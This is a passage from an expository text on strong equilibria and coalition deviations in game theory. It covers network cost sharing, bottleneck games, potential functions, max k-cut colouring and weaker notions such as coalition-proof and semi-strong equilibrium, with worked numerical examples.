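| **Same origin, any destinations** | Extension-parallel | Series-parallel |
| **Any origins and destinations** | Extension-parallel | Multiextension-parallel |

Each entry is exact, meaning that on any other network some costs of the same type produce a game with no strong equilibrium. Falling costs guarantee a strong equilibrium on more networks, but where rising costs guarantee one, every Nash equilibrium is strong. When sharing a road lowers its cost, an equilibrium can have all players on the worse road, and this can happen on any network that offers a choice of roads. When sharing raises the cost, a group can gain only by spreading out in a way its members could not manage alone, and extension-parallel networks prevent this.

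For players with a common origin, the existence proof constructs the strong equilibrium piece by piece along with the network. In each piece, the players who cross it from start to end get their lowest possible cost there. If a group deviates after two pieces are joined in series, its members who travel through both cannot gain in the first. They would all have to gain in the second, which is impossible because the players' choices there already form a strong equilibrium.

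### Splitting the cost of a link

In *Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games*, Epstein, Feldman and Mansour (2007) had earlier proved much of the positive result for links with a fixed cost that users split equally. They also found a series-parallel network that has no strong equilibrium when users have different origins and destinations.

In this example, two players have to pass through a hub. Player 1 can reach it by a direct link that costs 2, or by a link that costs 1 to player 2's origin and then a link that costs 3 from there to the hub. Player 2 has to use the link that costs 3. Beyond the hub, the roles are reversed. Player 1 has to use a link that costs 3 to reach its destination, and player 2 can take either a direct link that costs 2 or the same link as player 1 and then a final link that costs 1.

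Player 1 pays $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$ to reach the hub by the detour and 2 by the direct link, so it prefers the direct link. Player 2 faces the same choice beyond the hub. In the only Nash equilibrium, therefore, both use their direct links and each pays 5. If both take their detours, each pays $1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4$. As in the seaside example, each player gives up a little to help the other, and both end up better off. Here, each detour costs the player who takes it 0.5 and saves the other 1.5.

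Equal splitting is one kind of falling cost, and it guarantees a strong equilibrium in some networks where other kinds do not. Epstein and colleagues show that when players have a common origin and split costs equally, the Wheatstone network always has a strong equilibrium, although it is not series-parallel. Holzman and Monderer construct other falling costs under which the same network has no strong equilibrium.

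A strong equilibrium of a cost-sharing game can have a higher total cost than a Nash equilibrium that is not strong. In a four-player case of an example from Epstein and colleagues, everyone wants to connect to the same source, and all four can share a link that costs 1.02. Player 1 also has a private link for 1 and player 2 a private link for 0.5, while players 3 and 4 have a link for 0.5 that only they can use. When all four share, each pays 0.255, and nobody can do better alone. But players 3 and 4 can move to their own link together and pay 0.25 each. The other two would then pay 0.51 each, so player 2 switches to its private link, and player 1 does the same rather than pay 1.02 alone. The result is the only strong equilibrium, and it costs 2 in total instead of 1.02. Players 3 and 4 each save 0.005, while players 1 and 2 together pay 0.99 more.

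Epstein and colleagues prove that when $n$ players split the cost of shared links equally, any strong equilibrium costs at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ times as much as the cheapest solution. For 100 players, this limit is about 5.2, whereas a Nash equilibrium can cost up to 100 times as much.

They also let players choose how much to offer for each link, which is built if the offers cover its cost. If the players have a common origin, every strong equilibrium in this game has the lowest possible total cost, and every series-parallel network has a strong equilibrium. Other networks may have none. In their example, three players can share a connection that costs 3, or any two can share one that costs slightly less than 2. If all three share, some pair pays at least 2 in total and can switch to a cheaper connection. If a pair has its own connection, the third player has to buy another,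 bringing the total to nearly 4, so the players who are paying can gain by switching back to the connection that costs 3.

### When some players may not use some links

When the cost per user falls as more players share a link, bans can destroy a strong equilibrium even on a very simple network. In an example that follows Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, two players travel from the same start to the same end, and users split the cost of each link. One link, which costs 3, leads from the start to a junction. Two links lead from the junction to the end, one costing 1 and the other 3. A direct link from start to end costs 3.5. Without bans, both players would go through the junction and take the link that costs 1, for a total of 2 each.

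Now suppose that player 1 may not use the direct link and player 2 may not use the cheap one. Player 1 still takes the cheap link, because even sharing the expensive one would cost 1.5. Player 2 would have to pay $1.5 + 3 = 4.5$ to go through the junction, so it takes the direct link and pays 3.5, while player 1 pays 4. If both took the expensive link from the junction, each would pay only 3, but player 1 would then want to switch to the cheap one. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium, although the network is extension-parallel and the players have the same origin and destination.

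Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz prove that if such bans can take any form, falling costs guarantee a strong equilibrium only in games that amount to choosing a single facility, where different options share no facilities except those that everyone must use. For rising costs, they report that any set of options that fits on a tree still guarantees a strong equilibrium under such bans. The two-bridge example is consistent with this, since the drivers are in a strong equilibrium after they swap.

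Holzman and Monderer's results for falling costs are much more positive because their players may use any route between their own origin and destination. A designer who wants agents to share links should therefore be careful about restricting their routes, since this can remove a strong equilibrium that the network would otherwise guarantee.

### Traffic lights that respond to use

Real roads may fit neither pattern. *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong* (Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski, 2025) reports a simulation of 15 vehicles, 10 of them autonomous, on a network with two routes and adaptive traffic lights. When all 15 took the same route, no vehicle could save time by switching alone. But three autonomous vehicles that switched together all arrived earlier, while other drivers' journeys took longer.

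On two parallel routes whose travel times rise with use, no group of drivers at equilibrium can all gain by switching routes together. Adaptive traffic lights break that condition because they respond to traffic, so a road can become faster when several vehicles start using it. They can also make one road's travel time depend on traffic on another, since more green time for one approach to a junction usually means less for the others.

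In the simulation, more vehicles stood to gain by joining once the group had formed. One sequence of such moves ended with four autonomous vehicles on the second route, which Psarou and colleagues identify as a strong equilibrium. They suggest that the operator of a robotaxi fleet could run simulations overnight to find groups that would gain by changing routes together. This would require predicting travel times for a huge number of route combinations, which is feasible for 15 vehicles but not for a city. However, an operator might not need to find the best group, since any group whose members all gain is enough to upset the equilibrium.

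## Functions that keep track of group moves

An ordinary potential records how a player's own move changes its payoff, but not how members of a group change one another's payoffs. This does not matter in the games and networks of the previous two sections where every Nash equilibrium is strong. In other games, a function of the joint choice may still lead to equilibria that withstand deviations by many groups, or even by all of them. One option is to keep the ordinary potential and identify which group moves raise it. Another is to look for a different function that rises with every profitable group move.

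### Players who care who is with them

Konishi and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on social interactions, study players who care about what they choose and about what others choose. Political scientists have used a model of this type to study how 17 European nations sided with the Allies or the Axis in the Second World War. Player $i$'s payoff is

$$u_i(a) = v_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} p_{ij}(a_i, a_j).$$

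The first term is the action's intrinsic value to the player. The second adds up the effects of the other players, which are positive for friends and negative for rivals. Effects are mutual, so each player in a pair gets the same amount from the other. The game then has the exact potential

$$P(a) = \sum_i v_i(a_i) + \sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} p_{ij}(a_i, a_j).$$

$P$ counts the effect within each pair once, although both players receive it. This makes no difference when one player moves alone. But if a group $S$ moves from $a$ to $b$, the sum of its members' gains counts the effects between members twice. Let $I_S$ be the sum of these internal effects, counted once per pair. Then

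$$P(b) - P(a) = \sum_{i \in S} [u_i(b) - u_i(a)] - [I_S(b) - I_S(a)].$$

A profitable group move therefore lowers $P$ only if the internal effects improve by more than the members' total gain.

The earlier example of two drivers and two roads fits this model. Each driver is worse off by 2 when they share road $a$ and better off by 2 when they share road $b$. Their joint move from $a$ to $b$ therefore improves the effect between them by 4, which is twice their total gain.

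### Group moves that raise the potential

The drivers' problem disappears if the effect between two players is the same whichever action they share. If a group moves together from one action to another, its members' effects on each other do not change, so $P$ rises by the members' total gain. Konishi and colleagues call such a move a "single-group" deviation, and a state that withstands all such deviations a "weak landscape equilibrium". Under this condition, every maximiser of $P$ is a weak landscape equilibrium.

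They get a stronger result if, in addition, players at different actions do not affect each other. A deviation is "gradual" if members who end up at the same action all come from the same action. Members can swap actions or leave one action for several others, but members from different actions cannot move to the same one. A state that withstands all gradual deviations is a "landscape equilibrium". Under the two conditions, every potential maximiser is a landscape equilibrium.

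To see why, suppose a group makes a profitable gradual deviation. If some action gains members and loses none, the members who arrive there would have gained just as much without the rest of the group, so they have a profitable single-group deviation, which raises $P$. Otherwise, the moves form one or more rings, in which all the members who leave one action go to the next. The members of any one ring would also gain without the others. Two members of a ring share an action after the move exactly when they shared one before it, so the internal effects stay the same and $P$ rises. In both cases, the players could not have started from a maximiser of $P$.

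If there are only two actions, every group deviation is gradual, because players who arrive at one action can only have come from the other. Under the same two conditions, a potential maximiser is then a strong equilibrium. This can help choose among many Nash equilibria. Konishi and colleagues cite a model of African countries that chose between Western and Eastern paths of development after the war. It has 46 players and 86 Nash equilibria.

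The other Nash equilibria may not be strong. If two friends each gain 2 from choosing the same action and an extra 0.5 from action $a$, both choosing $b$ is still a Nash equilibrium, but both would gain by switching to $a$ together, as with the two agents on the worse channel.

### Groups that gather from different places

With more than two actions, players from different places may agree to meet. Konishi and colleagues give an example with three players. Players 1 and 2 each gain 3 from being together, players 1 and 3 each gain 1, and players 2 and 3 each lose 2. Only these actions are ever worth considering:

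| | **First option** | **Second option** |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | a, worth 0 | c, worth −3.5 |
| **Player 2** | b, worth 0 | c, worth −0.5 |
| **Player 3** | c, worth 0 | d, worth −0.5 |

The only Nash equilibrium is $(a,b,c)$, where everyone is alone and gets 0. But players 1 and 2 can meet at $c$ and gain 0.5 each, so the game has no strong equilibrium. Their total gain is 1 and the effect between them rises by 3, so $P$ falls from 0 to −2. The two players come from different actions, so the deviation is not gradual, and $(a,b,c)$ is still a landscape equilibrium.

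The new arrangement does not last either. A series of profitable solo moves leads back to the start:

| **Joint choice** | **Payoffs** | **P** | **Next profitable move** |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Players 1 and 2 go to c |
| (c, c, c) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | −2 | Player 3 goes to d |
| (c, c, d) | −0.5, 2.5, −0.5 | −1.5 | Player 1 goes to a |
| (a, c, d) | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | −1 | Player 2 goes to b |
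| (a, b, d) | 0, 0, −0.5 | −0.5 | Player 3 goes to c |

Maximising $P$ may not find a strong equilibrium even when one exists. Another of the paper's examples has twelve players in four teams of three. Teammates are friends, the four team leaders are also friends with one another, and all other pairs are rivals. There are five places, which have no value of their own. A player's payoff goes up by 1 for each friend at the same place and down by 1 for each rival there.

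$P$ reaches its maximum of 12 when each team has a place to itself, which gives every player 2. The four leaders can then move to the empty fifth place, where each gets 3. The players they leave behind get 1 each, and $P$ falls to 10. Konishi and colleagues show that the new arrangement is a strong equilibrium, although the total payoff has dropped from 24 to 20.

In that game the actions have no intrinsic value, so $P$ is half the total payoff, and no arrangement can improve on a maximiser of $P$ for some players without making others worse off. This can fail when actions have intrinsic values. Suppose $a$ is worth 2.6 to players 1 and 2, $b$ is worth 2.6 to players 3 and 4, and $c$ is worth 0 to everyone. Players 1 and 2 each lose 1 from being together, as do players 3 and 4, but any other two players each gain 1.5 from being together. The only Nash equilibrium, which also maximises $P$,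 has players 1 and 2 at $a$ and players 3 and 4 at $b$, and each gets 1.6. If all four met at $c$, each would get 2.

A game can also have several strong equilibria with different values of $P$. In an example with six players, one strong equilibrium groups players 1, 2 and 3 together and the rest in another group, for a potential of 11, while another groups players 2, 3 and 4 together and the rest in another group, for a potential of 10. Which strong equilibrium maximises $P$ can depend on the size of the payoffs, even when players' rankings stay the same. Konishi and colleagues describe a game in which splitting into three pairs and splitting into two groups of three are both strong equilibria, with potentials of 6 and 5.6 respectively. If the benefit to each partner falls from 2 to 1.85, no player's ranking of the possible groups changes, so both equilibria remain strong. But the potential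 of the three pairs falls to 5.55, so the two groups of three now maximise $P$.

An option to stay away can also cause trouble, because people who stay away usually have no effect on each other. Suppose four people can attend an event or stay away for a payoff of 0. Persons 1 and 2 each gain 2.1 from the other's presence, as do persons 3 and 4, but each person loses 1 for every member of the other pair who attends. $P$ is highest, at 2.1, when only one pair attends. The other pair then gains by attending too, since each member gets $2.1 - 2 = 0.1$, but $P$ falls to 0.2. Everyone attending is a strong equilibrium. Such a move is impossible if nobody ever benefits from another person's presence, and Konishi and colleagues prove that a potential maximiser is then again a landscape equilibrium.

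The largest group whose deviations always raise $P$ depends on the sizes of the gains and effects. Suppose each friend adds 1, there are no rivals, and players differ only in which actions they are allowed to use. Payoffs are then whole numbers, so each member of a deviating group gains at least 1. A pair gains at least 2 in total and can add at most 1 in internal effects, so $P$ rises. Three friends who move from three different places to the same one gain at least 3 in total but may add 3 in internal effects, so $P$ may not rise. This fits a result in *Coalition Resilient Outcomes in Max k-Cut Games* (Carosi, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2018), which reports that these games always have a 2-strong equilibrium but may not have a 3-strong one.

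### Strong potentials

A strong potential is a function $F$ of the joint choice that rises whenever a group makes a profitable deviation. Holzman and Law-Yone introduced it in their 1997 work on congestion games. Unlike an exact potential, $F$ need not rise by the same amount as anyone's payoff. In a common-interest game, the shared objective $W$ is a strong potential because a group gains only when $W$ rises.

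*Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property* (Harks, Klimm and Möhring, 2009) proves that a finite game has a strong potential exactly when no sequence of profitable group moves returns to its starting point. One direction is immediate, because a strong potential $F$ would rise at every step of such a cycle and end higher than it started, even though the joint choice is the same.

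For the other direction, suppose there are no cycles. A sequence of profitable moves then never visits the same joint choice twice, so it has to end. Let $L(a)$ be the number of moves in the longest sequence that starts at $a$. If a group can move profitably from $a$ to $b$, a sequence from $a$ can begin with that move and continue with the longest one from $b$, so

$$L(a) \ge L(b) + 1.$$

The function $F(a) = -L(a)$ therefore rises with every profitable group move. It reaches its maximum of 0 at the strong equilibria, the joint choices from which no group can profitably move.

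The game in which players 1 and 2 meet at $c$ has no strong potential, since its profitable moves form a cycle. A game with such a cycle can still have a strong equilibrium. The earlier example of two players who each have a favourite room has one, although even solo moves can cycle there.

If a game has a strong potential, players who keep making profitable moves, alone or in groups, always end up at a strong equilibrium. But if they can only move alone, they may stop at a Nash equilibrium that is not strong. The two agents are at such an equilibrium when both use the worse channel, even though $W$ is a strong potential for their game. So a strong potential guarantees that a strong equilibrium exists, but not that every Nash equilibrium is strong.

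### Players who care only about their worst facility

The function $-L$ has little practical use because calculating it requires knowing every sequence of profitable moves. Harks and colleagues instead look for a list of numbers that depends on the joint choice and gets smaller with every profitable group move. To compare two lists, they sort each from highest to lowest. The smaller list is the one with the lower number at the first position where the two differ. A game has the "lexicographical improvement property" if such a list exists.

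Their main example is the bottleneck game, in which each player uses one or more facilities and its cost is the highest cost among them. Data transfers are often like this, because the most congested link limits the speed of the whole connection. Suppose transfers 1 and 2 both use link $x$, with a delay of 6, while transfer 3 uses links $y$ and $z$, each with a delay of 1. With a second user, the delay on $y$ would be 4 and the delay on $z$ would be 5. Now transfer 1 moves to $y$ and transfer 2 moves to $z$:

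| | **Transfer 1** | **Transfer 2** | **Transfer 3** | **Sorted list** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6, 6, 1 |
| **After** | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5, 5, 4 |

Both movers gain, but the total delay rises from 13 to 14 because transfer 3 loses more than they gain together. The sorted list still becomes smaller. If each transfer's cost were the sum of its delays, transfer 3's cost would rise from 2 to 9, and the sorted list would change from (6, 6, 2) to (9, 5, 4), which is larger.

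The same thing happens in any bottleneck game in which an extra user never lowers a facility's cost. Let $h$ be the highest cost among the deviating group's members before the move. After the move, every member's cost is below $h$. An outsider's cost can rise only if a member has joined one of its facilities, and that facility's cost must also be below $h$ because it can't exceed the joining member's cost. So nobody's cost rises to $h$ or above, and at least one member's cost falls from $h$. The sorted list of players' costs therefore gets smaller.

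Harks and colleagues replace the list with a single number, the sum of the costs, each raised to a power $M$. If $M$ is large enough, the highest costs dominate the sum, so every profitable group move lowers it, and the negative of the sum is a strong potential. In the data transfer example, $M = 2$ is enough for the move in the table, which lowers the sum of squares from 73 to 66.

This guarantee is much broader than the ones for costs that add up, because players can have any sets of options and a facility's cost can depend on who uses it, not just on how many do. The two weekend visitors in the previous section would have a strong equilibrium if they judged a weekend by its worse day. Going north together would cost each of them 2, while any plan with a day at the South Beach would cost at least 2.5.

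A bottleneck game has a strong equilibrium that also minimizes the highest cost any player faces. At that equilibrium, lowering one player's cost would raise the cost of another player whose cost was already at least as high. For some road networks, an algorithm can find a strong equilibrium quickly.

Harks and colleagues add that their results for bottleneck games carry over to the weak convention. The first section's game of three jobs on two identical machines is a counterexample. It is a bottleneck game, because each job uses one machine and a machine's cost never falls when a job joins, but it has no strictly strong equilibrium. When one of the two jobs sharing a machine moves to the other machine, the sorted list of costs stays (2, 2, 1).

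A bottleneck game can also have Nash equilibria that are not strong. Harks and colleagues describe two players who travel from $s$ to $t$ through towns A and B. The roads from $s$ to each town and from each town to $t$ cost 0 for one user and 1 for two. The two roads between the towns, one in each direction, always cost 1.

Suppose one player goes through A and then B, and the other through B and then A. Each pays 1 because of the link roads. If one of them switches to a route through only one town, it shares a road with the other and still pays 1. But if both switch, one going only through A and the other only through B, both travel for free.

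### When players also choose how to use a facility

*Strong equilibrium in games with common and complementary local utilities* (Kukushkin, 2014) covers games in which players choose both which facilities to use and how to use them. All users of a facility receive the same "local utility" from it, which can depend on who they are and what they do there. An extra user never raises this utility. Each player's payoff is the lowest local utility among the facilities they use.

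Kukushkin proves that these games have a strong potential, also based on sorted lists. Since payoffs are now benefits instead of costs, the comparison starts with the lowest one, and every profitable group move improves the list. The result also covers infinite sets of actions under some continuity conditions.

For example, suppose two households each have an income of 3 and divide it between private spending and a shared park. Each household's payoff is the smaller of its private spending and total spending on the park. If both contribute 1, each has 2 left and the park receives 2, so both payoffs are 2. They cannot both get more than 2, because each would have to contribute less than 1, and the park would then receive less than 2. Neither household can do better by changing its contribution alone, so this is a strong equilibrium.

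Suppose instead that each household's payoff is its private spending plus 0.6 times the total amount spent on the park. Each unit contributed lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.4, so neither household contributes and both get 3. If both gave their whole income, each would get 3.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no strong equilibrium exists.

Taking the minimum of the local utilities is essentially the only rule that always works. Kukushkin proves that for any substantially different way of combining them, some game of this type does not even have a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium.

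The condition that extra users do not help is also necessary. In one of Kukushkin's examples, facilities $a$ and $b$ each give a local utility of 1 to a lone user and 3 to each of two users, while $c$ gives 0 and 2. Player 1 can use all three facilities or only $a$, and player 2 can use all three or only $b$. If both use all three, the lowest local utility is 2, so each gets 2. If one player withdraws to its single facility, it gets 3, because the other player still uses that facility, and the other player's payoff falls to 0. If both withdraw, each gets 1, so the game is another prisoner's dilemma.

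A strong potential also exists when extra users never lower the local utilities and each player's payoff is the highest local utility among the player's facilities. In this case, the comparison of sorted lists starts with the highest payoff.

### Graph colouring

Harks and colleagues apply their result to wireless terminals that choose among base stations, where the total interference at a station affects every terminal there. If each terminal is instead affected only by its own conflicts with neighbours, terminals at the same station no longer have the same cost, and the result does not apply.

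This second version is the max k-cut game. The players are the points of a graph, each chooses one of $k$ colours, and each receives 1 for every neighbour with a different colour. In the weighted version, each pair of neighbours has a weight, and players receive that weight instead of 1. The cut is the number of neighbouring pairs with different colours, or their total weight, and a colouring is optimal if it makes the cut as large as possible.

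The game fits Konishi and colleagues' model because sharing a colour with a neighbour lowers both players' payoffs by the same amount, whichever colour it is. The cut is a potential, so every optimal colouring is a landscape equilibrium. With two colours, such a colouring is also a strong equilibrium. With three or more, neighbours who leave different colours may gain by making outsiders worse off.

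On weighted graphs, profitable group moves can form a cycle, so no strong potential exists. Carosi and colleagues show that cycles can occur even if a group may move only when no smaller part of it could gain by itself. In their example, four players change colours together and each gains a small amount. One of them can then do better by returning to its old colour, which gives another a reason to return, and so on until all four have their original colours again.

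For unweighted graphs, the earlier formula for $P$ implies that a group move raises the cut by the members' total gain minus the net number of conflicts removed inside the group. The conflicts are subtracted because separating two members who had the same colour adds 1 to each of their payoffs but only 1 to the cut. Each member of a group of $s$ players must gain at least 1, so the group can gain without raising the cut only if it removes at least $s$ internal conflicts.

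This makes many optimal colourings strong. If every player has at most $2k - 1$ neighbours, then at a Nash equilibrium each has at most one neighbour of its own colour, because a player with two could switch to a better colour. A group of $s$ players then has at most $s/2$ internal conflicts, which is too few for all of them to gain by moving together. With three colours, this covers every graph in which players have at most five neighbours. Carosi and colleagues also prove that every unweighted graph has a colouring that withstands deviations by any group whose members are all neighbours of one another.

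They also proved that optimal colourings of unweighted graphs are 5-strong. Garuglieri, Madeo and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Colorings of Max k-Cut Game*, raised this to 7-strong and conjectured that every optimal colouring is strong. Gogoi (2026), in *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games*, disproved the conjecture for every $k \ge 3$, with a counterexample developed in dialogue with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The known results for optimal colourings are now:

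| | **Weighted graphs** | **Unweighted graphs** |
|---|---|---|
| **Two colours** | Always strong | Always strong |
| **Three or more colours** | Always 3-strong, but four players can sometimes gain | Always 7-strong, but 16 players can sometimes gain |

With three colours, Gogoi's graph has 91 players. The 16 who deviate belong to four sets of four, called A, B, C and D. The other 75 form three sets of 25, and each of them is a neighbour of everyone in the other two sets of 25. This effectively forces each of these sets to have a colour of its own. In an optimal colouring, the deviating players can make these changes:

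| **Set** | **Colour before** | **Colour after** | **Each member's conflicts before** | **Each member's conflicts after** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **B** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Each of the 16 players gains 1, but only if the others move too. The members of A have neighbours in C, so they gain by moving to colour 3 only if those neighbours leave it. The members of C need their neighbours in B to leave colour 2, and the members of B need their neighbours in A and D to leave colour 1.

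Before the move, there are 16 conflicts inside the group and 8 with outsiders. Afterwards, there are none inside the group and 24 with outsiders. The cut stays the same, so the new colouring is also optimal, but the members have passed 16 conflicts on to the outsiders. The deviation is not gradual, because colour 2 gains players from both colour 1 and colour 3.

Gogoi's result leaves open whether a strong equilibrium always exists. Carosi and colleagues could not settle this in 2018, and Gogoi still listed it as an open problem for unweighted graphs in October 2026. Another colouring of the 91-player graph, perhaps even an optimal one, might be strong. Nobody has proved that every weighted graph has a strong equilibrium either, since such a proof would also cover unweighted graphs. It could not use a strong potential, because group moves can cycle, and it could not rely on every optimal colouring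 being strong.

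## Weaker requirements when no state withstands every group

Landscape equilibrium ignores some group moves because of where the members come from. A weaker requirement can also ignore a group move because its members would gain by abandoning it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players gain if they switch from defection to cooperation together, but each could then raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1 by defecting again. The two firms from the earlier example earn 18 each if they agree to cut output to 3, but a firm that breaks the agreement and produces 4.5 earns 20.25. The two robots with marginal-contribution rewards get 8 each if both move to site B, but a robot that goes back to A alone gets 9.

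### Coalition-proof equilibrium

Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider strong equilibrium too demanding, because it requires an agreement to withstand even deviations that would not survive further deviations. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, had proposed a weaker requirement for players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. For such players, an agreement, or a group's plan to abandon it, is meaningful only if it is self-enforcing.

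Coalition-proofness is defined recursively. With one player, a choice is coalition-proof if it gives the highest payoff. With $n$ players, suppose we have already defined the term for games with fewer players. If the players outside a group $S$ keep their actions $a_{-S}$, the members of $S$ play a smaller game among themselves.

- A joint choice $a$ is self-enforcing if, for every group $S$ that leaves out at least one player, $a_S$ is coalition-proof in the smaller game among the members of $S$.
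- A joint choice is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing joint choice gives every player strictly more.

With two players, "self-enforcing" means "Nash equilibrium", so a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof unless another one is better for both players. Mutual defection is coalition-proof because the prisoner's dilemma has no other Nash equilibrium. The firms' outputs of 4 and the robots' choice of site A are coalition-proof for the same reason.

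Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, because a group with no profitable deviation has no self-enforcing one either. Under coalition-proofness, a member of a deviating group can abandon the group's plan alone or with other members, but not with an outsider.

### Why the weaker requirement changes nothing in common-interest games

In a finite common-interest game, the coalition-proof equilibria are exactly the strong equilibria, which are the joint choices that maximise $W$. The proof is by induction on the number of players.

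With one player, both terms mean a choice that maximises $W$. Now suppose the claim holds for every game with fewer than $n$ players, and take a game with $n$. If some players' actions are fixed, the others still share the objective $W$, so they play a smaller common-interest game. By assumption, $a$ is therefore self-enforcing exactly when

$$W(a) \ge W(b_S, a_{-S}) \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ of at most } n-1 \text{ players and every } b_S.$$

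Let $a^*$ maximise $W$. Then $a^*$ meets this condition, so it is self-enforcing. Since no joint choice gives anyone more, it is also coalition-proof. If $a$ does not maximise $W$, then $a^*$ is a self-enforcing joint choice that gives every player strictly more than $a$, so $a$ is not coalition-proof.

A poor equilibrium therefore fails the weaker requirement too. In the earlier game where three agents get 10 if all pick $A$, 6 if all pick $B$ and 0 otherwise, all-$B$ withstands every pair. But all three agents can agree to switch to $A$, and none of them would want to break that agreement. Members break an agreement only if they prefer another outcome, which cannot happen when the group has chosen the best outcome for everyone. The proof only compares values of $W$, so it also covers players whose payoffs differ but who rank the joint choices in the same order.

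### Games with no coalition-proof equilibrium

When interests differ, even this weaker kind of equilibrium may not exist. Liu and colleagues adapt an example from Bernheim and colleagues in which three players divide five coins. Each player votes for a ranking of the three players. If at least two vote for the same ranking, the top player in it gets three coins, the second gets two and the last gets none. If all three votes differ, nobody gets any coins.

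At a Nash equilibrium, at least two votes must match. If they all differed, a player ranked in the top two by someone else's vote could win coins by copying that vote. So one player gets 3 coins, another gets 2 and the third gets none. Call them players 1, 2 and 3. Players 2 and 3 can now both vote for the ranking 2, 3, 1, which raises player 2's payoff to 3 coins and player 3's to 2.

Neither player 2 nor player 3 can gain by abandoning this plan. Player 2 already has the most that anyone can get. Player 3 could do better only by copying player 1's vote, and only if that vote puts player 3 first. But then player 3 could have gone from 0 coins to 3 by copying it before the plan, so the players would not have been at a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore vulnerable to a plan like this, so the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium.

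A potential game with three players can lack a coalition-proof equilibrium. With two players, a finite potential game always has one, because it has at least one Nash equilibrium and they cannot all be worse for both players than another one. Konishi and colleagues' three-player example, in which players 1 and 2 meet at $c$, has an exact potential, but its only Nash equilibrium is not coalition-proof. Once the two players have met, either would drop from 0.5 to 0 by leaving, so their plan is self-enforcing. Player 3's later move spoils the meeting for player 1, but the definition ignores that move because it assumes that outsiders stay put.

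### Semi-strong equilibrium

Semi-strong equilibrium is simpler because it requires only one check of a group's plan. Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Strengthening Nash Equilibria*, credit the idea to Penn, Polukarov and Tennenholtz. A plan rules out a state if every member gains and no single member could then gain more by changing its own action. Two members might still want to break such a plan together, so more plans qualify than under coalition-proofness, and fewer states are equilibria. Every strong equilibrium is semi-strong, and every semi-strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, so all three coincide in common-interest games.

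Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is semi-strong, because either player would break a plan to cooperate. Oren, Schapira and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Pay or Play*, give a three-player game that separates the concepts. Everyone gets 0 if players 1 and 2 choose different actions. If they choose the same action, the payoffs are as follows, with the amount for each of players 1 and 2 first and player 3's second:

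| | **Player 3: c** | **Player 3: d** |
|---|---|---|
| **Players 1 and 2: c** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Players 1 and 2: d** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If everyone chooses $d$, all three can switch to $c$ and get 4 each instead of 1. No player would then deviate alone, so all-$d$ is not semi-strong. But players 1 and 2 would then switch back to $d$ together and get 6 each, so the move to $c$ is not self-enforcing, and all-$d$ is coalition-proof. All-$c$ is neither semi-strong nor coalition-proof, because players 1 and 2 can gain by switching to $d$ together. Oren and colleagues show that the game has no semi-strong equilibrium even if players randomise.

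They also describe a class of games in which every Nash equilibrium is semi-strong. Each player either pays a fixed cost or takes a risk that never gets smaller when others take it too, like computer owners deciding whether to buy protection against a virus. If players don't randomise, a Nash equilibrium in these games withstands every group deviation, so the weaker concept matters only when they do randomise.

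For example, suppose the safe choice costs a player 2.1, while the risky choice costs 1 if only one player takes it and 2 each if both do. Both players take the risk, at a cost of 2 each. If each instead chooses by tossing their own coin, the expected cost falls to 1.8 each. But when one player tosses a coin, the other can lower their expected cost to 1.5 by taking the risk for certain, so both would abandon the coin toss.

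### Minimising the incentive to deviate

Liu and colleagues take a different approach. They count every group deviation, but look for the outcome that groups have the least reason to leave. A mediator draws a joint choice $a$ from a probability distribution $\pi$, and a group can instead commit to actions $b_S$ before it learns the draw. A "minimum average-strong equilibrium" is a distribution that solves

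$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{S,\, b_S} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[u_i(b_S, a_{-S}) - u_i(a)\right].$$

The quantity to minimise is the highest average gain per member that any group can achieve. A minimum always exists in a finite game. For each group and deviation, the average gain is linear in the probabilities, so the largest of these finitely many gains is a continuous function of $\pi$. It therefore has a minimum on the set of all distributions, which is closed and bounded.

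In the prisoner's dilemma, the solution is to toss a coin to decide which player cooperates while the other defects:

| | **Most a lone player can gain** | **Most the pair can gain, per player** | **Total payoff** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both defect** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Both cooperate** | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| **Coin toss** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

In this game, tolerating a small incentive for players to deviate alone is worthwhile. Allowing a solo gain of 0.1 raises the best total payoff from 0.4 to 1.0, while raising the allowance to 0.4 adds only another 0.2. Liu and colleagues call the best total payoff for each allowed solo gain the "exploitability welfare frontier".

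The outcome is still not stable in the usual sense, because either player alone, or both together, would gain 0.1 each by deviating. The result also depends on when players can deviate. A player who has already been told to cooperate knows that the other will defect, and can gain 0.2 by defecting too.

A group's average gain can be positive even if some members lose, so the measure suits groups whose members can compensate one another. Where they cannot, minimizing the measure may not select a strong equilibrium even when one exists. In the earlier crowding game, facility $f$ gives 6 to a lone user and 2 to each of two, while $g$ gives 1 and 0. Both players using $f$ is a strong equilibrium, but splitting up would raise the average payoff from 2 to 3.5, a gain of 1.5. A direct calculation gives a minimum of 0.375, which the mediator reaches by sending both players to $f$ a quarter of the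 time and otherwise splitting them up, with a fair coin deciding who gets $f$.

This problem does not arise in a common-interest game. If all the players can deviate together, the minimum is 0, and the solutions are the distributions that put probability only on joint choices with the highest $W$.

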